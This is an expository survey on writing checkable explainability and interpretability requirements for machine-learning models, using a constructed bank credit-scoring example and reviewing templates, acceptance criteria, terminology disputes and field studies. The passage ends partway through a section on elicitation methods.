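# Explainability and interpretability as requirements when choosing a machine-learning model

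## What it means to require that a model be explainable

Machine-learning models derive their behaviour from data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Requiring a model to be explainable or interpretable means requiring that somebody be able to understand what it does. Organisations that build or buy models often put one of these words into a project's requirements. Some then use it to decide which algorithms developers may choose from, usually allowing linear models and decision trees and excluding neural networks. Two research fields deal with this practice. Requirements engineering studies how to find out what people need from a system and write it down so that someone can check it. Explainable AI, or XAI, studies ways of making models understandable.

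Suppose a bank wants a model that estimates the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay, and the compliance officer adds a requirement that the model be explainable. Everyone involved can agree to this, partly because each person can take "explainable" to mean something different.

A requirement that a model be explainable leaves open who the explanation is for, what it covers, when it is given and how good it must be. In lending, a refused applicant wants to know what counted against her, the loan officer wants to know when to distrust the score, and the bank's validation team wants to know whether the model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. The explanation could cover one refusal or how the model treats postcodes in general. It could be given before anyone applies, with the decision, or a year later in response to a complaint. Naming the two largest factors might be enough,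 or the bank might have to show that applicants understood the letter explaining the decision.

American law specifies part of what an explanation must contain for one audience, people who are refused credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors it actually considered (Broniatowski, 2021, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). This helps the applicant but does very little for the team validating the model.

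*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), a requirements-engineering paper, makes the same point more generally. It argues that a system is explainable only to some target group and with respect to some aspect. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four earlier definitions and merged them. They define an explanation as information that contributes to a member of a target group understanding some matter, in a given context and for a given goal. A system is explainable if it has a means of producing such explanations. For the bank, the group might be refused applicants, the matter a single refusal, the context a letter, and the goal a decision on whether to contest it or apply again later. Leue and colleagues then tightened the definition to require that the information be provably correct and help measurably. Their examples are a smart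 coffee machine and a traffic-control system, where engineers can derive explanations from a design model. A bank using a model learned from data would find it much harder to prove that its explanations are correct.

### Requirements, criteria and priorities

A requirement states what a system must do or be, in terms that let someone later decide whether the system meets it. A functional requirement specifies what the system does, for example that the credit model shall return a probability for every complete application. Quality requirements concern how well or in what manner the system works, such as how fast it answers or whether applicants can follow its reasons. Many engineers call these non-functional requirements, as do Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*.

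*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) counts constraints, as well as quality requirements, as non-functional requirements. It defines a constraint as a requirement that limits the choice of solutions more than the functional and quality requirements make necessary. For example, "Refused applicants must be able to understand the reasons" is a quality requirement, while "Use a decision tree" is a constraint unless no other model would meet that requirement. A team that moves from the first to the second without noticing has ruled out most of machine learning by assuming that only a decision tree would do.

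An acceptance criterion is the test or threshold that decides whether a system meets a requirement. *A Framework for Managing Quality Requirements for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2024) gives examples from automated driving: a lane-identification model must reach an accuracy of 99.99%, and an object-detection function must respond within 0.001 seconds. Both can be checked with test data and a clock. Explainability is harder to check, and the same paper uses it as its example of a quality for which new measurements are difficult to establish. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 44.1% reported that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small. People who like such tools may also have been more likely to respond,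 which would, if anything, make the figure more striking.

Requirements can also conflict, so a team gives each one a priority level, such as mandatory, secondary or optional, and uses these ranks to decide which requirement to compromise on. If one model catches more bad loans and another makes it easier to write an honest refusal letter, the bank needs to have decided beforehand which matters more. Elicitation, which means finding out from the people concerned what they need, comes before all of this.

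A team can also choose whether to set a quality requirement on the data, the model or the whole system, as Habibullah and Horkoff point out. The compliance officer's requirement, "The credit model must be explainable", covers only the model. But the applicant deals with the bank, and a well-briefed employee with the right records might be able to answer her questions even if nobody could interpret the model.

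### What the models look like

An algorithm family is a group of learning methods that produce models of the same form. Training on particular data then yields a fitted model, with its own size and features. Broniatowski shows the difference in two formulas. The family is *y = f(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)*, where the *x*'s are inputs and the *a*'s are numbers still to be found; the fitted model is *y = f(5x₁ + … + 9xₙ)*, with the numbers filled in. For the bank's problem, fitted models from the main families would look roughly like this:

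- Linear regression gives one weight to each input feature, and the prediction is the weighted sum. Logistic regression passes that sum through an S-shaped curve, so that the result is a probability. In a scoring system the weights are small whole numbers, points that a clerk can add up on paper.
- Generalized additive models replace each weight with a curve. The contribution of income might rise steeply at first and then flatten out. The contributions still add up, so a reader can look at a plot of each feature separately, although some versions also include terms for pairs of features, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) notes.
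- A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the applicant. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a class label or, for numerical predictions, an average value. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements, in which the first condition that fits the applicant decides the outcome. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out that anyone can rewrite a tree as rules, while the reverse does not always work.
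- A nearest-neighbour model has no formula of this kind. It consists of the stored records of past applicants and a measure of similarity, and a new applicant receives the commonest outcome among the few past ones most like her.
- Ensembles combine many models, usually trees. A random forest contains hundreds of trees, each grown on a random sample of the data, and takes their vote or average. Boosted trees come one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left, and the prediction is their sum.
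- A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, bends the result with a simple non-linear function and passes it to the next layer. Large language models are neural networks with billions of weights or more that produce text piece by piece.

Roughly the upper half of this list has a reputation for being readable. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) listed decision trees, rules and linear models as the small set that researchers recognised as interpretable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), however, reports general agreement that rules, scores, regressions and trees are comprehensible when they have few parameters, but no universal consensus beyond that.

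The requirement applies to the fitted model, and choosing a particular model family does not guarantee that it is met. A decision tree that asks at most three yes-or-no questions has at most 2³ = 8 leaves, and a loan officer could keep it on a card. A decision tree that asks up to twenty questions can have 2²⁰ leaves, a little over a million. Similarly, a logistic regression might have twelve weights, or five thousand if the bank feeds it every word in the applicant's correspondence. Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can work through all of it by hand and reach its output in reasonable time. The small tree has this property, known as simulatability, but the large one does not.

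Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that large language models have no known form that is interpretable by design. Someone who needs an interpretable model can choose a shallow decision tree, but there is currently no equivalent choice among large language models.

### Two words without agreed meanings

"Explainable" has no settled meaning, which makes it harder to say which of these models meet the compliance officer's requirement. In *Can Requirements Engineering Support Explainable Artificial Intelligence?*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2022) compared definitions from five works and found no agreed definition of either explainability or interpretability. They proposed defining interpretability as looking at the model, so that a stakeholder can follow how inputs and outputs go together, and explainability as looking inside it, at its inner workings. Their table of existing definitions includes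 one from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton that nearly reverses this, with interpretability answering "how does the model work?" and explainability answering "what else can the model tell me?"

Practitioners seem to side with Lipton. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who build or study explainable language software. Ten tied interpretability to the model's internals, and ten tied explainability to the reasons for an output, regardless of the internals. This reverses the proposal of Habiba and colleagues. Seven of the 15 considered the words interchangeable. The sample is too small for the proportions to mean much, but even two people with opposite definitions can derail a requirements meeting.

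Other authors define the terms differently. Habibullah and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a system's internal mechanics in human terms, and interpretability as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships in the data. Broniatowski, writing for the US standards institute NIST and drawing on experimental psychology, treats them as separate requirements. In his account, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation describes what the output means for a user's decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, to use his example, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. He also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who defines an interpretable model as one with a usefully constrained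 form, and an explainable model as a black box with a second model added to explain it.

These differences affect which models meet the requirement. Suppose the bank trains a neural network and adds a tool that charts how much each feature moved an applicant's score. In Rudin's terms, the model is then explainable but not interpretable. On a plain reading of Habiba and her co-authors, it is at best interpretable, because the chart relates inputs to an output but does not show the model's inner workings. By Broniatowski's account, the chart goes some way towards an explanation, but the applicant may still lack an interpretation, because a bar labelled "credit utilisation" does not tell her what to do next.

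The confusion is widespread. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, listed more than thirty notions that researchers had linked to explainability, such as "mental fit" and "cognitive relief". Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that only 11% contained any formal definition of an explainability objective. That figure is approximate because a language model read the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a hand-checked sample of 25 answers. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent and traces the differences to the intuitions of separate disciplines.

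A team may define its terms as it likes, and Habibullah and colleagues advise teams to write a catalogue of definitions. But the bank will also want to use other people's evidence, such as a table that scores neural networks low on "explainability" or an experiment on "interpretable" models. It will then be relying on the definitions used in that work, even if they differ from its own.

The international standards bodies chose a practical way out. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) concedes the "terminological inconsistency" and uses explainability as the umbrella term, for a property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The usage from here on keeps that emphasis on an audience but holds the two words apart:

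- *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand a model from its own form, without an added tool. This is close to the definition of interpretable models that Paterakis (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, adopts.
- *Explainability* is the degree to which a system can give particular people the explanations they need, by whatever means.

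Under these definitions, a model can be interpretable without its decisions being explained to the people they affect. For example, a bank that gives a refused applicant only a page of regression weights has an interpretable model but hasn't explained the refusal to her. A model that nobody can read may still be explained well enough for the purpose, depending on the tools used to explain it.

### Kinds of explanation

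A local explanation covers one decision, such as why this applicant was rejected. A global explanation covers the model's overall behavior, such as how a short employment history generally affects its decisions. The applicant mostly needs a local explanation and the validation team mostly needs a global one, so a requirement that doesn't specify the scope may meet neither need.

In a small logistic regression, global and local explanations both come directly from the model's few weights. The list of weights is the global explanation. For a local explanation, the bank multiplies each weight by the applicant's value for that feature and compares the products with those of a typical applicant to see which features lowered her score.

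With a boosted ensemble or a neural network, the bank would usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate tool produces after training. Two such tools were the most common among the people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed. SHAP starts from a baseline output and divides the difference between that and the applicant's score into a contribution from each feature. LIME varies the applicant's details slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results, which holds only in that neighbourhood. (The word "post-hoc" has a second meaning that can cause trouble in a requirements document. Leue and colleagues use it for timing, so that any explanation delivered after the event is post-hoc, even one read straight off a decision tree.)

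Unlike a model's own weights, a post-hoc explanation can misrepresent the model. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. A tool could produce a clear, plausible list of reasons that had little effect on the score. A bank that sent out such a list would be worse off than one that sent nothing, because Regulation B requires the bank to give the factors it actually considered.

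### From the demand to the algorithm

To get from the compliance officer's demand to a list of permitted algorithms, the bank first has to turn the demand into a requirement with an audience, a subject, a moment and an acceptance criterion, and give it a priority level. Then it has to work out which algorithm families can meet that requirement.

The requirement can lose precision at either step, and the second is harder than it looks. To rule out a model family, the bank needs reason to think that no fitted model from that family would pass the criterion, whatever explanation tool the bank could realistically add. To admit a family, it needs reason to think that the particular model it ends up with would pass. Knowing that some decision trees are readable is therefore not enough to admit decision trees as a family.

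Evidence on how to write the requirement comes from methods that researchers have proposed and from field studies of teams at work. Evidence for choosing a model family comes from published tables that rate algorithms, mathematical results on how hard each family is to explain, and benchmarks that measure how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Legal texts bear on both steps, because a statute can fix the audience and content of an explanation, and a supervisor could in principle go further and name a kind of model. Other studies test explanation tools or measure what people understand when they have a model in front of them. These kinds of evidence differ in what they can show. A theorem about linear models covers every linear model, including ones with five thousand weights, but doesn't show whether a loan applicant would understand one. An experiment can measure understanding,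 but only for the people and fitted models in the study.

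## Methods for writing explainability requirements that can be checked

All quality requirements are hard to write down. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, point out that most knowledge about them is tacit, and that a team has to translate an abstract goal into something the software does. In their example, the goal of a comfortable smart home becomes a function that dims the lights when the occupant is tired. A bank that wants its credit model to be "explainable" must translate its goal in the same way. Researchers have proposed several methods for doing this, but most have had very little testing.

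### A sentence with blanks

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Kohl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) proposes a template that specifies the target group, the context and what must be explained. Much later work builds on it. The bank could write: "The credit system must be explainable for refused applicants, when they receive the refusal letter, with respect to the reasons for the refusal."

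What counts as an explanation depends on the target group. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, gives the example of a navigation system that sends a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because of a radio message about an accident. The system's log, which records this message, explains the detour to an engineer, but an ordinary driver would need something like an accident symbol on the map. The explanation has to work for a representative member of the group, meaning someone with its typical knowledge and abilities, so one driver who can't read maps doesn't make the whole system unexplainable. However, the bank could weaken the requirement by choosing an unrealistic representative, such as an applicant with a degree in finance.

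The template has no field for the algorithm, and the explanation may come from the system itself, another system, a manual or a human expert. So a requirement in this form can't by itself exclude neural networks.

Leue and colleagues made the template their top requirement, R0, and placed nine sub-requirements under it. They worded R1 to R6 with "must" and R7 to R9 with "should":

- R1, producibility: the system has some means of producing explanations.
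- R2, understandability: the information contributes to a representative person's understanding.
- R3, presentation, and R4, content: that person can take in the form of the explanation and make sense of what it says.
- R5, correctness: the explanation follows from provably correct models of the system and its context.
- R6, goodness: the explanation is correct and also measurably helps the person to understand.
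- R7, timing, and R8, scope: the system can adapt when it explains (before, during or after the event) and whether it explains locally or globally.
- R9, modelability: engineers can model the recipient, the context, the system and the explanation itself.

The researchers also mapped the dependencies among these requirements. For example, goodness needs correctness and understandability, and understandability needs suitable presentation and content. If refused applicants cannot understand the bank's letter, the map gives a reason to check whether its presentation or its content is at fault. To test the set, the researchers wrote two scenarios about a traffic-control system, one with a commuter whose car changes route and one with an ambulance driver approaching a busy junction. They found a use for all nine requirements, but two scenarios they wrote themselves are a weak test, and they do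 not present the set as complete.

Filling in a template does not guarantee that a requirement can be checked. Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues used a similar template in *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, with blanks for the addressee, the aspect to be explained, the source of the explanation and the context. They applied it to software that identifies the phase of a surgical operation from sensor data. One of the original requirements was that the software log "meaningful error messages". In the rewritten version, a surgeon wants a visual interface to explain such errors "in an intuitive and understandable framework". This version improves on the original by specifying who the explanation is for, but "intuitive and understandable" is no easier to test than "meaningful".

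### Adding a threshold

The missing piece is an acceptance criterion. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, write it as an inequality:

*Q(M) ≥ ε*

Here *M* is the means of producing explanations, *Q* is a measure of their quality, and *ε* is the minimum quality, chosen by the people who receive the explanations. In the paper's example, a hospital robot and a nurse compete for the same medical kit, and the nurse wants to know what decides who gets it. She rates a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, and the system meets the requirement if the average rating is at least 4.

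The requirement's form is sound, but its usefulness depends on *Q*. The researchers suggest a second measure that doesn't need the nurse, which is to generate several explanations of the same event with different tools and treat strong disagreement between them as a sign of low quality. This is cheaper, but the tools could agree on an explanation that is wrong or that no nurse could follow.

Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, went much further and wrote the requirement as a logical formula that a computer can check. Slightly simplified, it is:

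*□ (ψ → ∃X. Kₐ (X causes ψ))*

The box means "at every moment", so whenever the outcome *ψ* occurs, there must be some pattern *X* in person *a*'s own actions that *a* knows caused *ψ*. Here, "knows" means that *X* causes *ψ* in every possible run of the system that *a* could not tell apart from the actual one, given what she has observed.

The main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. Suppose Ann bids at the third step and loses to Ben, who bid at the second. She could have won by bidding at the first step, or possibly at the second, where a tie would have been settled by chance. If she can see only her own bids and the auctioneer, she can't rule out that Ben bid at the first step, in which case bidding at the second would not have helped her. She therefore doesn't know why she lost, and the auction fails the requirement. The auction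 passes if everyone's bids are visible, but it may then break a privacy requirement, which the same logic can express and the same program can check.

This is the most exact of the methods, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It has two limitations for a bank. The prototype handles models with up to several thousand states, whereas a credit model with twelve inputs that each take a hundred values has 100¹² = 10²⁴ possible applications. The more basic limitation is that the formula guarantees Ann has enough information to work out the cause, but she may still not work it out.

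### Five steps, and a rank for each requirement

Explainability has to compete with accuracy, privacy, speed and cost, and the methods so far say little about how. Habibullah and colleagues cover this in a framework for quality requirements in general, with self-driving perception software as the running example. It has five steps, though the researchers expect teams to go back and forth between them:

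1. *Select and rank.* The team picks the types of quality that matter for its system, starting from a list of those that are often important in machine learning. It then ranks them as, for example, very important, important or less important. Team members can do this by discussion or use an established prioritisation technique.
2. *Define and scope.* The team writes down what each type means for this system and which parts it applies to: the training data, the pipeline that trains the model, the model, its results or the whole system. In the running example, explainability applies to everything except the training data.
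3. *Balance conflicts.* The team records where one quality comes at the expense of another. For example, location data may make a model more accurate but expose people's movements.
4. *Choose measurements.* For each type, the team lists the measures it will use, with their formulas.
5. *Fill in a template.* Every individual requirement gets a record with an identifier, description, rationale, importance level, scope, measurement, target, conflicts, source and the name of the person responsible.

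The filled-in example is a requirement that a model detect lane divisions "with high accuracy". That phrase would be useless on its own, but the record also gives a measurement, the F-score, and a target of 99.99999%. (The F-score combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real lane divisions that the model finds.) The example measurements cover accuracy and reliability but not explainability, which the bank needs. One of them is measurable but wrong, because it requires improvements if the mean time between failures rises above a threshold, when a longer time between failures is better.

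There is little evidence that the framework works. The researchers held four interviews of about an hour with five practitioners, three of them from the car industry. They presented the framework and asked for opinions, but nobody had used it on a project. All five thought such a framework was needed. Three said filling in the template for every requirement would take too long. Three also wanted it to account for stakeholders' roles, which matters particularly for explainability because the template has no field for the audience. A team could easily add one from Kohl's sentence.

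The wording of the ranks deserves some care. "Very important" describes how much people care about a requirement, but not what happens if the system fails to meet it. The lane-detection example has the top rank, and yet its record notes that the system blurs faces and number plates to protect privacy, at some cost in accuracy. Many software teams instead sort requirements into "must", "should", "could" and "won't", a scheme known as MoSCoW. A team can tie these words to consequences:

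- If the system fails a *must*, the team does not release it. This is a mandatory requirement.
- The team may release a system that fails a *should*, but has to give a reason. This is a secondary requirement.
- A *could* is optional and is the first to go when time or money runs out.
- A *won't* is something the team has agreed to leave out for now.

No scheme of this kind settles a conflict between two musts, so a team that calls everything a must hasn't ranked anything. A must can also depend on a should. If we read the wording of Leue and colleagues as priority levels, correctness is a must and modelability only a should. But they also say that correctness depends on having models of the system and its context, so a team that dropped modelability would lose correctness too.

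Priority levels are also easy to confuse with levels of explainability. Bersani and colleagues define four levels of explainability. At the first, a system offers no explanations; at the second, it recognises the need for them and collects data; at the third, it gives local explanations; and at the fourth, it gives global ones. Some standards use similar grades. These levels and grades describe how much a system explains, and a bank could reasonably make a low level mandatory and a high one optional.

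### Three requirements for the lender

The following example is constructed, and its numbers are only illustrative. It combines Kohl's blanks with the measurement, target and importance fields of the five-step framework. The compliance officer's single sentence, "The credit model must be explainable", becomes three requirements, one each for refused applicants, loan officers and auditors. (The auditors here include the bank's validation team.)

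| Audience | Requirement | Acceptance criterion | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: refused applicants | When the bank refuses a loan, the system shall send the applicant a letter that names, in words she can understand, the three factors that lowered her score most. | Fifty past applicants each read a sample letter. At least 40 of them pick out its three factors from a list of eight. | Must |
| E2: loan officers | When a loan officer opens an application, the system shall show how far each factor raised or lowered the score. | Twenty officers each review 30 past applications, ten of which contain a planted typing error that changed the score. On average, they find at least eight of the ten. | Should |
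| E3: auditors | When the auditors request it, the system shall produce a report on how postcode affects scores across all applications. | Testers prepare ten versions of the model and build a postcode effect into five of them. Using only the reports, the auditors classify at least nine correctly. | Must |

The bank must by law give refused applicants its reasons, and it has decided not to run a model that its auditors cannot examine. It would also like its loan officers to understand the scores (E2), but would launch without this if there were a good reason. Ranking "explainability" as a single quality, as in the framework's first step, would have hidden this difference between E2 and the other two requirements. The difference can later determine which algorithms stay on the shortlist.

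### Ten properties of a well-formed requirement

These drafts look precise. The table shows how they measure against the ten properties that an explainability requirement should have, according to the guideline in *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026).

| Property | Instruction, in brief | Result for the lender's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Allow only one reading | E1 fails: "lowered her score most" could mean compared with the average applicant or with the average successful one, and the two may give different factors. |
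| Clarity | Write short, active sentences whose meaning is obvious | E2 and E3 pass. E1 is rather long. |
| Understandability | Use plain language that all stakeholders can follow | All pass. |
| Verifiability | Give measurable criteria | All pass. |
| Readability | Use short sentences and simple words | Same result as for clarity. |
| Structuredness | Follow a template | All pass. |
| Singularity | Cover one thing only | E1 fails: naming the right factors and using understandable words are separate demands. |
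| Objectivity | Rely on checkable facts, not judgements | E1 is doubtful: "words she can understand" is a judgement unless the criterion settles it. |
| Terminological clarity | Define the terms | All fail: E1 and E2 do not define "factor", and E3 does not say how large a postcode effect has to be to count. |
| Completeness | State the actor, trigger, behaviour and expected outcome, with everything needed for verification | E2 and E3 fail: E2 has no limit on false alarms, so an officer who flags every application finds all ten errors. E3 has no deadline. |

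Singularity is the most useful check here. The test for E1 measures whether people can read the letter, so a letter with three invented reasons would also pass. Splitting E1 would give the bank a separate fidelity requirement, with its own test of whether the named factors are the ones that lowered the score. Other properties add less. Clarity, understandability and readability have nearly the same instructions, so a shorter guideline might have worked as well.

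The list came from a literature search, interviews with three developers and a survey. Obaidi and colleagues screened 70 papers, kept eight as core sources and collected 24 candidate properties, which they cut to 21 because some overlapped or did not concern wording. Twenty people with experience of requirements then rated how useful each property was and chose their top five and bottom five. The respondents were 27 on average and nearly all implemented requirements in their jobs, so the ranking mostly shows what young developers want to receive.

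Correctness was among the properties they chose most often, but the researchers left it out on the grounds that nobody can judge it from the text alone, without knowing what the stakeholder needs and how she will use the system. They excluded audience orientation for similar reasons, although the audience is the first blank in Kohl's template. This is defensible for a guideline about wording, but it means that a requirement can meet the guideline without meeting the stakeholder's need. Suppose the bank repairs E3 until it has all ten properties. The auditors' real worry is that the model uses some stand-in for ethnicity, and postcode is only the one they thought of first. If the model picks up the same information from where applicants shop, E3 will be well formed, but the report it requires won't address that worry.

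Obaidi and colleagues also built the guideline into a tool in which a language model drafts a requirement, scores it from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests revisions. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now well behind current systems. Six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. The difference was only just statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.049). The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from practice, because everyone did the manual task first. Participants also used the guideline when writing by hand, so the study can't show whether the guideline itself helps.

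A saving of 26 seconds also matters little if the writing is a small part of the work. In the surgery project, Kücherer and colleagues recorded that one analyst took five and a quarter hours to apply their template to 14 candidate requirements. Filling in the template took 30 minutes, and the analyst spent most of the rest learning the method, deciding which requirements concerned explainability and drawing up example scenarios.

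Obaidi and colleagues asked 18 software developers to rate manual and tool-assisted versions of 18 requirements. The developers rated each version from −3 to +3 on whether its wording would help them implement the requirement and on how well it was written. The median rating for implementation was 1.5 for the manual versions and 2 for the tool-assisted ones. The median for writing was 1 for both. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

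The researchers also examined the tool's worst results. One requirement, for a mathematics app, called for explanations to make the interface easier to understand, perhaps through tooltips, an introduction for new users or clearer error messages. It did not specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to tell whether they had worked. By the guideline's own standards it lacked completeness, singularity and verifiability, so the tool's built-in checks had not been enough. Even so, its median rating for implementation was +1, on the favourable side of neutral. The researchers suspect that participants tended to rate things positively in general. Developers may also feel able to build from a vague requirement, with the vagueness causing problems only later, when someone has to test the result.

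### Passing the test without understanding

A more serious objection to all these methods is that a system can meet a measurable requirement without anybody understanding anything. *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* (Chazette and Schneider, 2020) distinguishes explanations, which it calls objective, from understanding, which is subjective. The objective part is much easier to test. A tester can confirm in seconds that a letter contains three factors. E1 goes further and involves real readers, but an applicant could tick "credit utilisation" on the list simply because she has just read those words, with no idea what they mean. Practitioners also seem to pay less attention to understanding. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (Habiba, Mauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that when eight practitioners at Daimler Truck reviewed their requirements, many discussions were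 about wording and not about whether explanations helped users to understand.

Asking people whether they understood an explanation does not show that they did. The nurse's rating from 1 to 5 measures how good the explanation seems to her, and *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* warns that feeling one has understood something is different from understanding it. The paper suggests looking at effects instead, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading an explanation of it. But it notes that the engineer can repair the bug without understanding it if the "explanation" simply contains the fix.

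E2 has the same flaw. If the screen marked suspicious entries in red, loan officers would find most of the planted errors without knowing how the score works. That might satisfy the bank, which mainly wants officers to notice bad scores, but the bank should then write the requirement as one for error detection rather than explainability.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* addresses the objection that defining explanations in terms of understanding only replaces one hard-to-define word with another. It replies that psychologists and cognitive scientists already study understanding, and that each field of application has to determine what counts as understanding there by studying the people concerned. This seems right, although it leaves the bank to do that work, which is the hardest part.

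Leue and colleagues, who define an explanation as something that must measurably help, treat understanding as a set of abilities, ranging from recognising content to designing something with it. A person understands something if she has at least one of these abilities. This makes understanding testable, but the threshold is lenient, because ticking factors on a list would probably count as recognising content. The bank would do better to specify which ability it wants.

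For E1, a more demanding test might show each reader two altered versions of the application, say one with a higher income and one with less debt, and ask which would have received the higher score. Many people could guess the answer from general knowledge, so a second group should answer the same questions without seeing the letter. The criterion would then be how much better the readers who saw the letter do. None of the methods determines how large that difference must be, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

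Obaidi and colleagues defend the guideline and tool more modestly, as help with drafting, and leave the requirements engineer to check that the text matches what people need. They acknowledge that they measured perceived quality and not later results, such as fewer defects or less testing effort. On this view, the ten properties are worth checking because a badly worded requirement cannot be tested at all, and the bank has to test for understanding separately.

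Such a test is expensive because E1 in its stricter form needs about a hundred people, and the result holds only for the kind of letters they read. If the bank retrains its model every few months and new factors start to appear in the letters, it will have to decide when to repeat the test. The requirement could specify this too, for example that the bank must repeat the test whenever a factor that no test reader has seen appears in more than 5% of refusals.

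## Field studies of teams eliciting explainability requirements

The lender's three drafts assume that the bank already knows what applicants, loan officers and auditors need. The ten-property guideline from Obaidi and colleagues cannot be used to check that assumption. Researchers have studied how teams find out what people need. They mostly used interviews and workshops, but in one case they followed a team for 18 months.

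### What practitioners report

For an early study, *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each. One, who worked in finance on creditworthiness and loan losses, described often constraining models to derive explanations from them. This meant looking for models that partition the input attributes, so people could see how inputs relate to outputs. The constrained models had less predictive power, but customers usually preferred them.

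A demand for explanations had already narrowed the choice of models, but the account omits most of the steps between the demand and the choice. Decision trees and some other models partition their inputs. The account gives no figure for the lost predictive power and does not indicate whether anyone checked that the customers understood the result. Another interviewee used fewer features whenever a smaller set performed about as well, which simplifies the fitted model without ruling out any algorithm family.

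Vogelsang and Borg observe that data scientists make most such decisions themselves. They argue that a requirements engineer should instead find out from users which situations call for an explanation.

Five years later, practitioners still had no standard way of doing this. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. The interviewees used SHAP and LIME to explain models to technical colleagues but had nothing comparable for end users. Ten described difficulty communicating with non-technical people, and seven complained of having no standard approach. One of the seven found it hard even to work out who the explanations were for, which is the first blank in Kohl's template.

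The interviewees also described drawbacks of explanations. Nine mentioned security or privacy, seven accuracy, and six computing resources or speed. One had worked on detecting car-insurance fraud, where explaining in detail why a claim looked suspicious could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. The bank has the same problem if it sends a detailed refusal letter to an applicant who made up an employer. The remarks about accuracy are harder to use. One practitioner said, "Better explainability leads to poor results," but this was an impression, not a comparison of two models on the same data.

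Samples of this size can reveal that a problem exists but give only a rough estimate of how common it is. If one in five practitioners had a problem, the chance that no interviewee had it would be 41% with four randomly chosen interviewees (0.8⁴) and 4% with 14. However, a result of seven out of 14 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 77%. That range also assumes random sampling, but eight of the 14 interviewees came through the researchers' own contacts and the other six through referrals.

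### Asking users what they want explained

Practitioners can describe users' needs only second-hand, but asking users directly has its own problems. Suppose the bank asks its loan officers, before any system exists, what they would want a credit model to explain. They have to imagine using it, and what people want in an imagined situation can differ from what they want in a real one. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) attributes this difference, called hypothetical bias, to people having to imagine themselves in a role or scenario they have never experienced.

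The bank could ask something more concrete, such as whether officers would like a chart of how far each factor moved the score. Most would probably say yes, because the offer seems to have no downside for them. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, call this the "why-not mentality", a term from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Better wording is unlikely to remove both this tendency and the hypothetical bias that comes with open questions.

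Unnecessary explanations have drawbacks. Deters and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can cause stress, add to users' mental load and reduce trust by revealing flaws in a system that had seemed flawless. The loss of trust may be a benefit if the system really is flawed. The bank would also spend money building and testing a chart that officers ignore.

The same research group has tried to avoid asking at all:

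- In one study, the researchers made explanations available at every point in a piece of software and recorded which ones people opened. This lets users take the cost of reading into account, but somebody has to write all the explanations first, which is impractical for a large system.
- In another, they looked for signs of a need for explanation in biometric data. Measures such as skin conductance and blood volume pulse gave some promising results but were not reliable enough.
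- Most recently, Deters and colleagues asked 66 people to recall when they had needed an explanation in software they had just used, and what they did at the time. The answers yielded 17 behaviours that a system could watch for, such as navigating back and forth or entering the wrong password several times. They also yielded eight kinds of system event and 14 emotions or physical reactions.

The 66 people described real episodes, which reduces hypothetical bias, but they may have misremembered what they did. Someone would still have to check usage logs to see whether these behaviours occur only when people need an explanation.

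### Interviews, focus groups and surveys

Most teams will ask people what they need explained, so it helps to know which method elicits the most requirements. In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) compared three methods at a large German IT consulting company whose staff used a web-based personnel system. They held 18 individual interviews and two focus groups of six people, and ran an online survey that yielded 188 usable responses.

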